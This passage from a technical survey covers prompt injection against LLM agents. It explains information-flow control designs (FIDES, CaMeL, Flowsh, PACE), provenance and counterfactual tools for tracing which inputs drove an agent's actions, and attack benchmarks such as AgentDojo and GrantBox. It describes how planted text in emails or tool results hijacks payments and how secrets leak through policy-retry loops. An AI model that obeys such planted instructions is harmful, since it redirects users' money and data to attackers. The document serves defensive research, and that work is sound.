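A counterfactual test replaces one input with neutral content and checks whether the later action still occurs, so it compares a single pair $u$ and $u'$. One such pair can disprove noninterference if the test is repeated enough to rule out chance, but no number of pairs can prove it, since the attacker may choose a text that nobody tried. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a finite collection of individual traces cannot establish noninterference for unrestricted inputs, because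 the property compares distributions over runs.

Noninterference is also stricter than most users would want. The suppliers' emails are supposed to change what the assistant writes in the tracker. A designer therefore has to decide which actions, or parts of actions, to protect. In the office run, the account number is an obvious candidate.

Information-flow control is the usual way to enforce some version of the property. It attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the labels on as the agent uses the data, and blocks actions whose labels break a policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a particularly strong guarantee. It presents a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code.

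Their theorem makes one concession, which is that untrusted input may affect whether a run finishes. The size of this effect is limited. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of visible outcomes for two different untrusted inputs, and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that the run does not finish, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

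If the agent fails to finish 10% of runs with one email and 4% with another, the distance on the left is at most 0.07. A run counts as unfinished if a policy check stops it, so a supplier who cannot redirect a payment may still be able to prevent it.

### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses three steps to enforce a weaker property on an ordinary agent loop.

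Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. The user's and operator's messages normally start as trusted and public. Tools label the data they return, field by field if necessary, so an email's body can be untrusted while its timestamp is trusted.

When data is combined, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. A language model's output therefore gets the combined label of everything in its context.

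**Check.** Before a tool with consequences runs, a policy engine requires

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \mathbf{T}$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments, and $\sqcup$ returns **U** if any of them is **U**. If the check fails, the call does not run. A separate check on outgoing data requires every recipient to have permission to read it.

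FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted with the hidden variables described earlier, which it creates only when a tool result would lower that trust. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted. A policy may make an exception for answers with few possible values, such as a yes or no to "is an invoice due?", because such answers can hardly carry an instruction.

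The policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For example, it could require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount. The payment at step 7 would then fail, because the account number came from B's email. If the assistant instead took the number from the supplier register, the payment would go through, and B could still inflate the amount. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* has a similar example, in which an email causes the second model to write an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person, which satisfies the policy because no untrusted text affected the decision to send. A stricter policy could require trusted content too, but the agent could then never send a summary of an outsider's email.

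The paper tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary agent let 152 attacks succeed. FIDES let 21 succeed with its policy checks turned off, because the planner could open variables and continue. With the checks turned on, the paper reports no successful attacks. AgentDojo scored three successes in this setting, but the paper excludes them on review. Its exclusions include attacks that change a text without changing the agent's calls or leaking data, so the result of zero does not cover false content inside a permitted action.

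The paper proves explicit secrecy for confidential data, which means that, for any fixed sequence of steps, what the agent writes to public places does not depend on secrets. The choice of steps may still depend on them, so an observer who sees the order of the tool calls could learn something. Full noninterference would close this gap, but it would essentially ban the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. For untrusted text, the check on $\ell_f$ also covers the decision to act, apart from policy exceptions such as the yes-or-no answer.

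### How CaMeL fixes the plan

CaMeL, proposed by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, does not let the agent revise its plan after reading untrusted data. As Garby and colleagues describe it, one model writes a program from the trusted request, another reads untrusted data but can only return values, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking labels. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, FIDES lets the planner look at the data, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted, whereas CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results at all.

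In the office run, the program would read the emails, fill in the tracker, send the summary, delete the draft and make the payment. It would be fully written before the assistant opened the inbox, so no email could add a shell command. The shell is therefore unreachable by design in this run, which nobody could have proved from a log. The same design prevents CaMeL from doing a task like "carry out the requests in this email", where the plan has to come from the email.

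Untrusted data can still supply the values that the program uses. If the user said to pay whatever account is on the invoice, the program takes the number from B's email, and only a policy on that argument could stop a false one. Data can also decide which branch of the program runs. If the program contains "if the invoice is due, pay it", B's email determines whether the payment happens, even if the account and amount come from the user. *SPA* (2026), which checks the plan before running it, accounts for this by giving each step $s$ the label

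$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}(s) = pc \;\sqcup\; \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the variables the step uses and $pc$ is the label of the conditions that led to it. A payment inside the "if" is then untrusted, because the due date is.

CaMeL also tracks conditions, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to true and resets it to false only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable labeled public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on it. The second gap is in a loop outside the interpreter that retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and an attacker can use the loop to repeat this until the whole secret is out. Both gaps leak secrets,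 but the first should also affect trust labels, since untrusted data could decide whether the reset runs.

Their language prevents the first leak by stopping any program before it changes a public conversation based on a secret. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs of an agent written in the language. Attacks can succeed despite a proof because the proof covers only the flows that the labels and the policy forbid, while a benchmark counts any outcome its authors defined as harm.

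### Label creep and its remedy

In all these designs, labels spread more easily than they disappear. This can lead to label creep, in which nearly everything is gradually marked untrusted or secret until the policy blocks most of the agent's work. Like an upper bound on reachability, the labels can then overstate the risk. When *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* added checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for messaging. FIDES with checks completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the messaging tasks.

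In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent label creep. They simulated teams of agents without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. This share is close to the reachable-effect fraction under the order rule, but it tracks secrets instead of untrusted text and includes all calls in the denominator. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout with direct links. Larger teams had less label creep. Densely connected layouts benefited most from the larger size, but their number of links to monitor grew with the square of the team's size. Even the ideal layout could not reliably prevent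 label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to remove labels.

One way is to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first run the model on the full context $C$ to get an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. They then check whether the model would have found $y$ nearly as likely with only the documents $C_{|L'}$ that a more permissive label $L'$ allows:

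$$U\big(p(y \mid x, C)\big) - U\big(p(y \mid x, C_{|L'})\big) \;\le\; \lambda$$

$U$ measures how well the model predicts the answer, and $\lambda$ is the loss the operator will tolerate. If the condition holds, the model answers again from the smaller context, and the new answer gets the label $L'$. In the office run, even without the emails, the assistant would still delete the draft, so the deletion would become trusted again. But it could not produce B's account number without B's email, so the payment would stay untrusted.

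The second answer matters for security because its text comes only from documents that the label allows. Untrusted documents still have a small influence, since they help decide whether the model switches to the smaller context. Dropping a label from the original answer is riskier because the judgement that an input had no influence may be wrong.

Xu and colleagues proved that weak signals cannot rule out influence. Their tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between parts of a text. To a first approximation, an input that receives no attention has no influence on the output, but an input that receives very little may still determine it. Other signals can also miss influence. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to an input would shift the model's output probabilities. If the model is 99.9% certain of the account number it is copying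 from B's email, small changes barely shift the probabilities, so the measured influence is close to zero even though the email supplied the number. When Xu and colleagues set GIF's threshold so that it missed 5% of real flows overall, all the misses were in the fifth of outputs the model was most confident about, where GIF missed 27.4% of real flows.

Combining all labels never misses a flow. Sightline guarantees only that, on average, it misses at most a chosen share of real flows, provided that new calls resemble the ones used to set its threshold. On AgentDojo, with that share set at 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels for an agent running Qwen3-8B. None of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a policy that used the remaining labels. The tradeoff suits an analyst who wants fewer false alarms, but it is a weaker basis for security because an attacker writes the input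 and has no reason to make the new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

### When a zero is a guarantee

A reachable-effect fraction of zero is a guarantee only if it follows from an enforced policy. Every privileged effect must be checked before it happens (complete mediation), and the policy must refuse any effect whose protected parts are untrusted. The labels must also be correct at the source and stay with the data as it moves. Under these conditions, the fraction is zero for the protected parts in every run, including runs under attack, and the operator can know this before the first run.

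The guarantee covers only what the policy protects. If the office assistant's policy required everything in a privileged effect to be trusted, the influence fraction would always be zero, but the assistant could not copy a supplier's figures into the tracker. If the policy protected only the decision to act and the account number, with an exception for whether an invoice is due, the harm fraction for misdirected payments would be zero, though the influence fraction could still be 3/5. For an agent whose job is to process strangers' text, a guaranteed zero is therefore realistic for a specific harm but rarely for influence in general.

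The shell is the hardest tool to mediate, because one command can start other programs whose effects are hard to predict. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks effects instead of commands. It records which files a command reads, holds back file changes until a check has passed, and sends network traffic through a proxy that can block requests. It also stores labels with the files so that the labels persist across sessions. No attack succeeded in 19 attack cases, even when the attacker had full control of the model's output after the injection. This is a much stronger result than showing that a model resists injection, because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

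Li and colleagues proved that some kinds of tool review, however careful, cannot justify skipping the runtime check. They describe a mail add-on whose code sends whatever text the model writes. One version comes with instructions to use a fixed template, and another with instructions to copy a password into the message. Because the code and the interface are identical, a review based only on them must give the same result for both versions, and the only safe result is to keep checking. Evidence that distinguishes the versions could still justify skipping the check.

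PACE, the paper's own system, checks each call just before it runs. It cuts recorded paths from untrusted or secret data to unsafe effects, and checks that the user's request authorises the effect. The proof covers only recorded paths, so it leaves out hidden calls inside a tool and text that the model has reworded without a record of its origin. It also applies to a stricter configuration than the one in the experiments. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the request authorises it, because in one part of the study the agent completed no tasks with the path check alone, compared with 66.7% without a defence.

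Human decisions can also undo the guarantee. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a user can endorse an email, which relabels it as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten, but any hidden instruction in the email also becomes trusted. A metric based on labels would then show zero influence from text that an outsider wrote. Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

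Without enforcement, a zero means only that the analyst found nothing. Tests on labelled traces can measure how often the analyst's method misses a real link. Attack experiments give better evidence than ordinary logs, but a zero from them is still not a guarantee. When Li and colleagues searched for attacks that would get past PACE, they succeeded on 0 of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 without a defence. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%, and it applies only to the search they ran, with at most 50 attempts per target.

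## Labelled traces: how accurately reachability can be recovered

The trace of the office run has only seven steps, so it is easy to see that supplier B's email provided the account number. An analyst with thousands of longer traces needs software to find such links, and the software will make mistakes. Researchers test it on labelled traces, for which they already know the correct links, and count the links it misses and the ones it wrongly reports.

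Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance record by where they come from. The software that runs the agent can log some of them directly, such as which arguments a tool received. The agent declares others by stating what it used. A person or a model infers the rest afterwards. The link between B's email and the payment has to be inferred, because it depends on what the assistant would have done without the email, and no log records that.

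### Matching text

NeuroTaint, the tool presented in *Ghost in the Agent* in April 2026, combines several ways of inferring links in finished traces. The analyst lists which tools are sources and which are sinks, and NeuroTaint compares the arguments of each call to a sink with what the agent read earlier. It starts with the comparison that needs the least computation and tries the next only if it finds no match.

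The method that takes the least effort is an exact marker. NeuroTaint adds a random string to the text that a source returns, and if that string appears in a later tool call, the content almost certainly came from that source. This requires control over what the agent reads, and it works only if the agent copies the marker. An assistant that took only the account number from B's email would not copy the marker.

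The next comparison is text overlap:

$$\sigma = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(d_{\text{src}}, d_{\text{sink}})|}{\min(|d_{\text{src}}|, |d_{\text{sink}}|)}$$

Here $d_{\text{src}}$ is the source's text, $d_{\text{sink}}$ is an argument of the later call, and LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order. An account number copied in full scores 1. NeuroTaint normally counts a score of 0.15 or higher as a match, and justifies this low threshold on the grounds that arguments tend to be short.

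Overlap fails when the agent rewrites what it read, as in the summary at step 5, so NeuroTaint also compares meanings. A small language model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The threshold is usually 0.60, but it is 0.85 for content from memory or a document store. The rest of a long web page can hide the similarity of one relevant sentence, so the last comparison splits the source into short passages and checks each one.

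When the agent stores a text in memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's source labels with it and restores them when the agent reads the text back, even in a session days later. NeuroTaint then includes the original source when it checks the next call to a sink, but a restored label alone does not count as a link.

### Asking the agent

*Agent-Sentry* collects declared links while the agent works. It adds fields to each tool's description, where the model has to enter the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. For the payment at step 7, the model might record that it copied the account number from the result of step 3.

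This gives the analyst a source for each argument with almost no extra work, but a model that is following an injected instruction may report the wrong source. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rejects self-explanation because a hijacked model can invent a justification for what it did. The *Agent-Sentry* paper admits that its self-reports are unreliable and checks them against the log. For example, if the model names the user as the source of an account number that also appears in an email, the software records the match. It also treats a source that does not exist in the trace as untrusted. These checks work for copied values, but they cannot verify the reported source of a decision, because there is no copied string to search for.

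### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test, which swaps one source for neutral content, can find links that affect only a decision, as when B's email persuades the assistant to delete the old draft. NeuroTaint's neutral content is a line such as "No relevant information found", and a changed argument counts as influence as well as a missing call. In the notation of *Ghost in the Agent*, $\Pi$ is the original run and $\Pi'$ is the run with the neutral content. The source influenced call $j$ if

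$$\text{tool}_j \notin \Pi' \quad \text{or} \quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'} \neq \text{args}_j^{\Pi}$$

This definition requires a second run, but NeuroTaint doesn't perform one. Instead, it describes both versions of the history to a language model and prompts it to predict whether the agent would still make the call in the second. The model outputs yes or no and a confidence, which is its own estimate and not a calibrated probability. Each prediction takes little compute, with an average of 457 tokens per question.

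Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such predictions are not enough, because someone reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused an action from what merely happened before it. They want testers to restore the agent to the moment before the action, change only the history it sees, and let it continue, or to validate their estimates on cases where someone has done this.

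AttriGuard reruns the agent before each tool call. It gives the agent the same history, but with the outside content rewritten to weaken any instructions in it, and blocks the original call if the agent doesn't propose a similar one. It keeps the earlier steps fixed so that the rerun cannot diverge for unrelated reasons. The reruns roughly double the number of tokens the agent uses.

AttriGuard also tests whether an action depends on the instructions in a text, while NeuroTaint tests whether it depends on the text at all. Without B's email, the assistant could not have paid B's account number, so NeuroTaint's test should find a link. A rewritten email without instructions might still contain the number, in which case the assistant would make the same payment in the rerun and AttriGuard's test would find no link. AttriGuard's test suits a defence against planted commands, but an analyst who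 used it to compute the influence fraction would miss links where the text supplied only facts.

Reruns can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and let a fixed script continue from it, with no language model involved. The restored states matched the originals on the usual check, a hash of their contents, but the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once this was restored too, all 24 cases matched. Comparing copies restored from the same snapshot would not have exposed the problem, because those copies had agreed with each other. A tester therefore needs a control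 that restores the state without changing the history, to measure how often restoring alone changes the outcome.

The agent's own model adds more randomness, so one rerun per source is weak evidence. In the office run, four privileged effects come after the two emails. If an analyst wants 20 reruns for each comparison, removing each email in turn takes 4 × 2 × 20 = 160 reruns. The controls take another 80, bringing the total to 240 for a trace with seven steps. This may be why NeuroTaint only asks what would happen without a source, instead of rerunning the agent.

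Removing one source at a time can also miss a link. If B had put the account number in both the email and an attached invoice, the assistant could still have made the payment if either one were removed, so the test would find no link to either. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples steps of a run and measures how the outcomes shift. It includes an estimator based on Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over different combinations of the others, but it has only been validated on synthetic cases.

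### TaintBench

The main test of NeuroTaint is TaintBench, a benchmark from the same paper with 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, content from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink, while in the other half, both may appear but the content should not travel between them. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive and by now old model. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority result was the verdict.

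The paper compares NeuroTaint with a rule based on FIDES, the enforcement system described earlier. Under this rule, much like the order rule, a path from a source tool to a sink tool counts as strong evidence that content travelled along it. The rule leaves out most of what FIDES does, such as hiding untrusted text from the planner, so its score doesn't measure how well FIDES itself performs.

| | NeuroTaint | Path rule |
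|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 187 | 108 |
| Real links missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 |
| Correctly cleared | 184 | 94 |
| Sensitivity: share of real links found | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| Specificity: share of the rest cleared | 92.0% | 47.0% |

The path rule performs about as well as chance. Some of its errors probably come from the set-up, because it never fired on 4 of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 real links it missed. On the other 16, it found 67.5% of the real links but correctly rejected only about 34% of the false ones, so it was still close to chance.

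NeuroTaint found every link that left a marker or an obvious text overlap, and 37 of the 40 links that required the counterfactual question. Most of its misses were among the 85 links where only a similar meaning remained, of which it found 75. It found 28 of the 30 links that crossed sessions or agents, while the path rule, which had nothing to connect the later session to the earlier one, found 5.

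NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms are more worrying when broken down by scenario. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the agent writes about the same topic as a source without using the source, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. It raised only two false alarms in the other 186 scenarios without a link. At least in these cases, it has essentially no ability to tell whether text came from a source or only shares its topic.

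The specificity may also be overstated, because the paper uses a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what it calls safe-control policies. If these are the policies for the scenarios without a link, the thresholds were set with knowledge of the right answers.

Older benchmarks would not have shown the difference between the two tools. On the basic version of InjecAgent, a collection of injection attacks, NeuroTaint has an F1 score of 0.994 and the path rule 0.993. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Neither tool raised a false alarm on InjecAgent, even though the path rule flagged more than half of the TaintBench scenarios that had no link. InjecAgent probably contains few or no harmless cases that could trigger a false alarm. Its labels also record whether an action was unsafe, not whether content travelled.

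Wang and colleagues point out that one run often fits several reasonable dependency graphs, so annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong. TaintBench avoids this by labelling each scenario according to its design. The label therefore stays the same whatever the agent does in a particular run, although two of the paper's authors reviewed the templates and some representative runs before scoring the tools.

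This matters when the agent ignores an injection. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.521 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agent and to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus refuses to follow a planted instruction, nothing reaches the sink and NeuroTaint correctly reports nothing, but the benchmark counts a miss. If NeuroTaint still found 93.5% of the real links, a recall of 0.547 would mean that content reached the sink in about 59% of the scenarios designed for it. But content may have reached the sink more often than that, with NeuroTaint missing more of it. Recall alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require labelling each run by what happened in it.

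### What the errors do to the fraction

A reachability metric is a total, so false positives and false negatives can cancel out. NeuroTaint flags 203 of the 400 scenarios (50.75%), and the path rule flags 214 (53.5%). The true rate is 50%, so both tools look accurate from the totals alone.

If $\pi$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the expected reported rate $r$ is

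$$r = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

The first term counts the real links that the tool finds, and the second counts its false alarms. With the error rates from TaintBench, the two tools would report the following:

| True rate | NeuroTaint reports | Path rule reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.3% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 25.1% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| 80% | 76.4% | 53.8% |

When few effects are reachable, NeuroTaint's figure is more than twice the true rate, because its false alarms on 8% of the many unaffected cases outnumber its correct detections of 93.5% of the few real links. The path rule reports about 53% regardless of the agent. If an operator halved the true rate from 80% to 40%, the path rule's figure would change by less than half a percentage point.

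Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For NeuroTaint, the denominator is 0.935 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.855, so a reported rate of 12.3% is corrected to (0.123 − 0.08) / 0.855, or about 5%. For the path rule, the denominator is 0.54 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.01, so every true rate from 0% to 100% corresponds to a reported rate between 53% and 54%. The corrected estimate would be −100% if the rule flagged 52% of effects and 200% if it flagged 55%.

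More data would barely help the path rule. With 1,000 independent effects and a true rate of 5%, the standard error of its reported rate is about 1.6 percentage points, and correcting the rate means dividing by 0.01, which raises the standard error to 158 points. NeuroTaint's corrected standard error on the same sample is 1.2 points.

Even for NeuroTaint, that 1.2 is too optimistic, because it treats the specificity as known. The specificity was estimated from only 200 scenarios, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.95. A reported 12.3% is therefore consistent with a true rate between zero and about 8%. The scenarios also share templates, so they provide less information than 200 independent cases would. The error rates also apply to whole scenarios, decided by majority vote, whereas the reachable-effect fraction counts individual effects in single runs.

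A second review can reduce the false alarms. The paper passed NeuroTaint's 203 flagged scenarios to a language model, which judged whether each flagged action was unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, this step removed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real links. At a true rate of 5%, the combination would report about 4.5%. However, the reviewer judged safety, and in real use an honest supplier's figures can influence a tracker without anything unsafe happening. If the reviewer removed such cases, the result would be closer to the harm fraction.

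The correction also assumes that the tool makes errors at the same rate on the operator's traces as on the benchmark. Scenarios with a shared topic make up 7% of TaintBench's cases without a link. An assistant that writes about the suppliers whose emails it reads could produce many more such cases. If they made up 20%, NeuroTaint's specificity would fall to about 0.79, and the tool would report a rate of roughly 24% when the true rate is 5%.

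The mix of cases can also distort breakdowns by source. In ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the high share is not evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which shows no clear difference between services and local sources.

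### PRISM: how input survives a model call

Xu and colleagues (March 2026) study reachability across the boundary between natural language and program code in a single model call rather than a whole trace. A program inserts a value into a prompt, a model answers, and the program uses the answer. Their method, PRISM, labels how the value survives the call.

It has 25 labels, based on how much of the value remains and what form the output takes. A value may survive word for word, as a paraphrase, as a summary, only as a signal (as when the model turns a review into a score of 4), or not at all. The form matters because the same words are more dangerous in a shell command than in a paragraph. PRISM treats a value as unreachable only if all of its labels indicate that the model ignored it, refused or lacked what it needed to use it.

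The researchers collected 8,119 pairs of inserted values and outputs from public Python programs. Three language models labelled every pair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 200 pairs, on which the kappa among all five labellers was 0.72. The models could see each other's answers and revise their own for up to three rounds, so if the 0.77 was calculated after those rounds, it overstates how well they agree independently. Only 7% of the inserted values did not survive in any form.

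Content reaches a dangerous operation much less often. Xu and colleagues used 353 pairs, each consisting of an inserted value and a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. Three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could get content to the operation in 110 of the pairs. Assuming that content gets through in every pair finds all 110 but adds 243 false alarms, for an F1 of 47.5%. PRISM's F1 was 81.7%, with a precision of 72.5% and a recall of 93.6%.

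The labels can explain only part of this improvement. PRISM first uses them to discard values that did not survive the model call, then has a language model analyze the program to determine whether the output can reach the operation. If 7% of the values in this sample were blocked, as in the full collection, the first step would remove about 25 pairs. PRISM correctly cleared around 200, so the program analysis must have cleared most of them. Splitting the question in two did help, since the same language model found only 39.1% of the real links when it assessed the model call and the program together.

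The paper's text gives 17 misses and 17 false alarms, but its headline precision and recall imply about 7 misses and 39 false alarms. Both versions produce a similar F1, but at a true reachability rate of 5%, the counts in the text would give a measured rate of about 11%, and the implied counts about 20%. Correcting a reachability figure therefore requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity, not just a published F1.

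Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, using the code from before and after each fix. PRISM got all 12 cases right. A baseline that assumes everything gets through gave a false alarm on every fixed version. Twelve correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%, even if the cases were independent. Keeping only attacks that the researchers could still reproduce also made the task easier. PRISM's labels describe outputs in which the model has already either acted on the injected content or ignored it, so the test shows that PRISM can recognise an attack that worked, which is easier than predicting one that nobody has tried.

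### Honest inputs that look like attacks

*Agent-Sentry* labels traces by what happened in each run, which avoids TaintBench's problem with stronger models. A trace is benign if no source the agent could read contained an injection. It is malicious if there was an injection and the final state shows its intended effect. Within a malicious trace, only the actions that match the attacker's goal count as malicious, so a legitimate email sent in the same run remains benign. The dataset has 3,299 benign traces and 2,081 successful attacks.

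However, these labels identify attacks, not influence. If the assistant copies an honest supplier's figures into the tracker, the action is benign in this dataset but reachable under the influence rule. The data can be used to measure how well a tool detects hijacked actions, but not how many ordinary links it misses.

On this dataset, the version of Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier allowed 96.4% of benign traces and blocked 96.8% of malicious ones. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, it still blocked 90.9% of attacks without retraining, but allowed only 64.4% of benign traces. Users in those tasks often leave all the important details to a file or message, as in "read this file and pay the bill". The recipient and the amount then come entirely from untrusted content, so the provenance graph looks like that of an injection.

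The false-alarm rate rose from 3.6% to 35.6% because users phrased their requests differently and the new tasks involved unfamiliar sequences of tools. If 5% of runs were malicious, Agent-Sentry would flag about 38% of all runs, and applying the correction with the old error rates would lower this only to 37%. Operators therefore need error rates from a labelled sample of their own traces, including requests that leave details to outside content.

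Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, isolated the same effect in a controlled experiment. They wrote 24 pairs of cases in which the agent takes the same authorised action, such as a transfer to Alice. The user provides Alice's account number in one case of the pair, and a legitimate tool provides it in the other. They scored each case with a measure modelled on *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. If the action depends more on untrusted text than on the user's request, the score is closer to that of an attack.

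When the account number came from the tool instead of the user, the score shifted towards an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. The average shift was larger than the one caused by changing the recipient to an unauthorised one. The measure correctly detected that the transfer depended on the tool's answer, but that dependence was not a sign of anything wrong.

The same problem affected AttriGuard, which reruns the agent. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference within the margin of error. A counterfactual test can therefore measure influence accurately and still predict harm poorly.

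## Attack experiments: how often a reachable path is turned into harm

In an attack experiment, a tester tries to exploit a reachable path. For the office run, the tester could hide an instruction in supplier B's email and check which account gets the money. After many attempts, the tester reports an attack success rate. Some testers report the share of attempts that succeed, and others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. On the same data, these two figures can differ by a factor of 60.

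### How testers build an injection experiment

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) set the pattern for most later experiments. Each test combines an ordinary user task, such as paying a bill, with text that the tester has planted in something the agent will read during the task. The planted text is meant to make the agent do something else, such as transfer money to another account. After the run, a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

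That check can use the final state of the simulated world or the trace, and the two sometimes give different results. If the assistant orders a payment to a thief and the payment service rejects it, the trace shows a successful hijacking but the bank balance is unchanged. If the assistant emails a file to an outsider and then empties its sent folder, only the trace shows the leak. Automatic checks are also sometimes wrong. In the FIDES evaluation described earlier, AgentDojo scored three successes that the researchers rejected on review.

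A careful tester also runs each task without the planted text, because an agent may do the harmful thing unprompted. The tester records whether the agent read the planted text, because an assistant that crashes before it opens B's email has an attack success rate of zero.

### GrantBox: real tools and no defences

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, argue that most benchmarks reveal little about agents with serious permissions because the tools are simplified. Their test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. Everything runs in an isolated container that testers can reset after an attack does damage.

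A language model wrote 100 harmless requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason attached. The testers ran every harmless request five times, planting a randomly chosen malicious request in the content each time, for a total of 500 attacks per model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent picks each tool call after seeing the result of the last one. In plan-and-execute mode, it writes a complete plan first and uses it as a guide.

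| Model | Success rate, ReAct | Success rate, plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| **Average** | **90.55%** | **79.05%** |

Planning first helped three of the four models, but far less than CaMeL's approach would suggest. Unlike CaMeL's fixed program, a plan that only guides the model still lets it follow new instructions it encounters along the way, and in this test the models usually did.

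Attacks succeeded somewhat less often when the damage was obvious. With Qwen3-Max in planning mode, 71% of attacks on infrastructure succeeded, compared with 91% of attempts to tamper with a workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks. When the models did identify an action as irreversible, they usually asked for confirmation.

GrantBox tested no defences, so under the availability rule the reachable-effect fraction would be 100% for every model in both modes. The success rates still range from 71% to 95%, a variation that the reachable-effect fraction can't show. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models are easier to hijack because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are weak evidence for this, and much more capable models have since had far lower attack success rates on other tests.

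### What the system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says injection robustness is the area of agent safety in which Opus 5 improved most.

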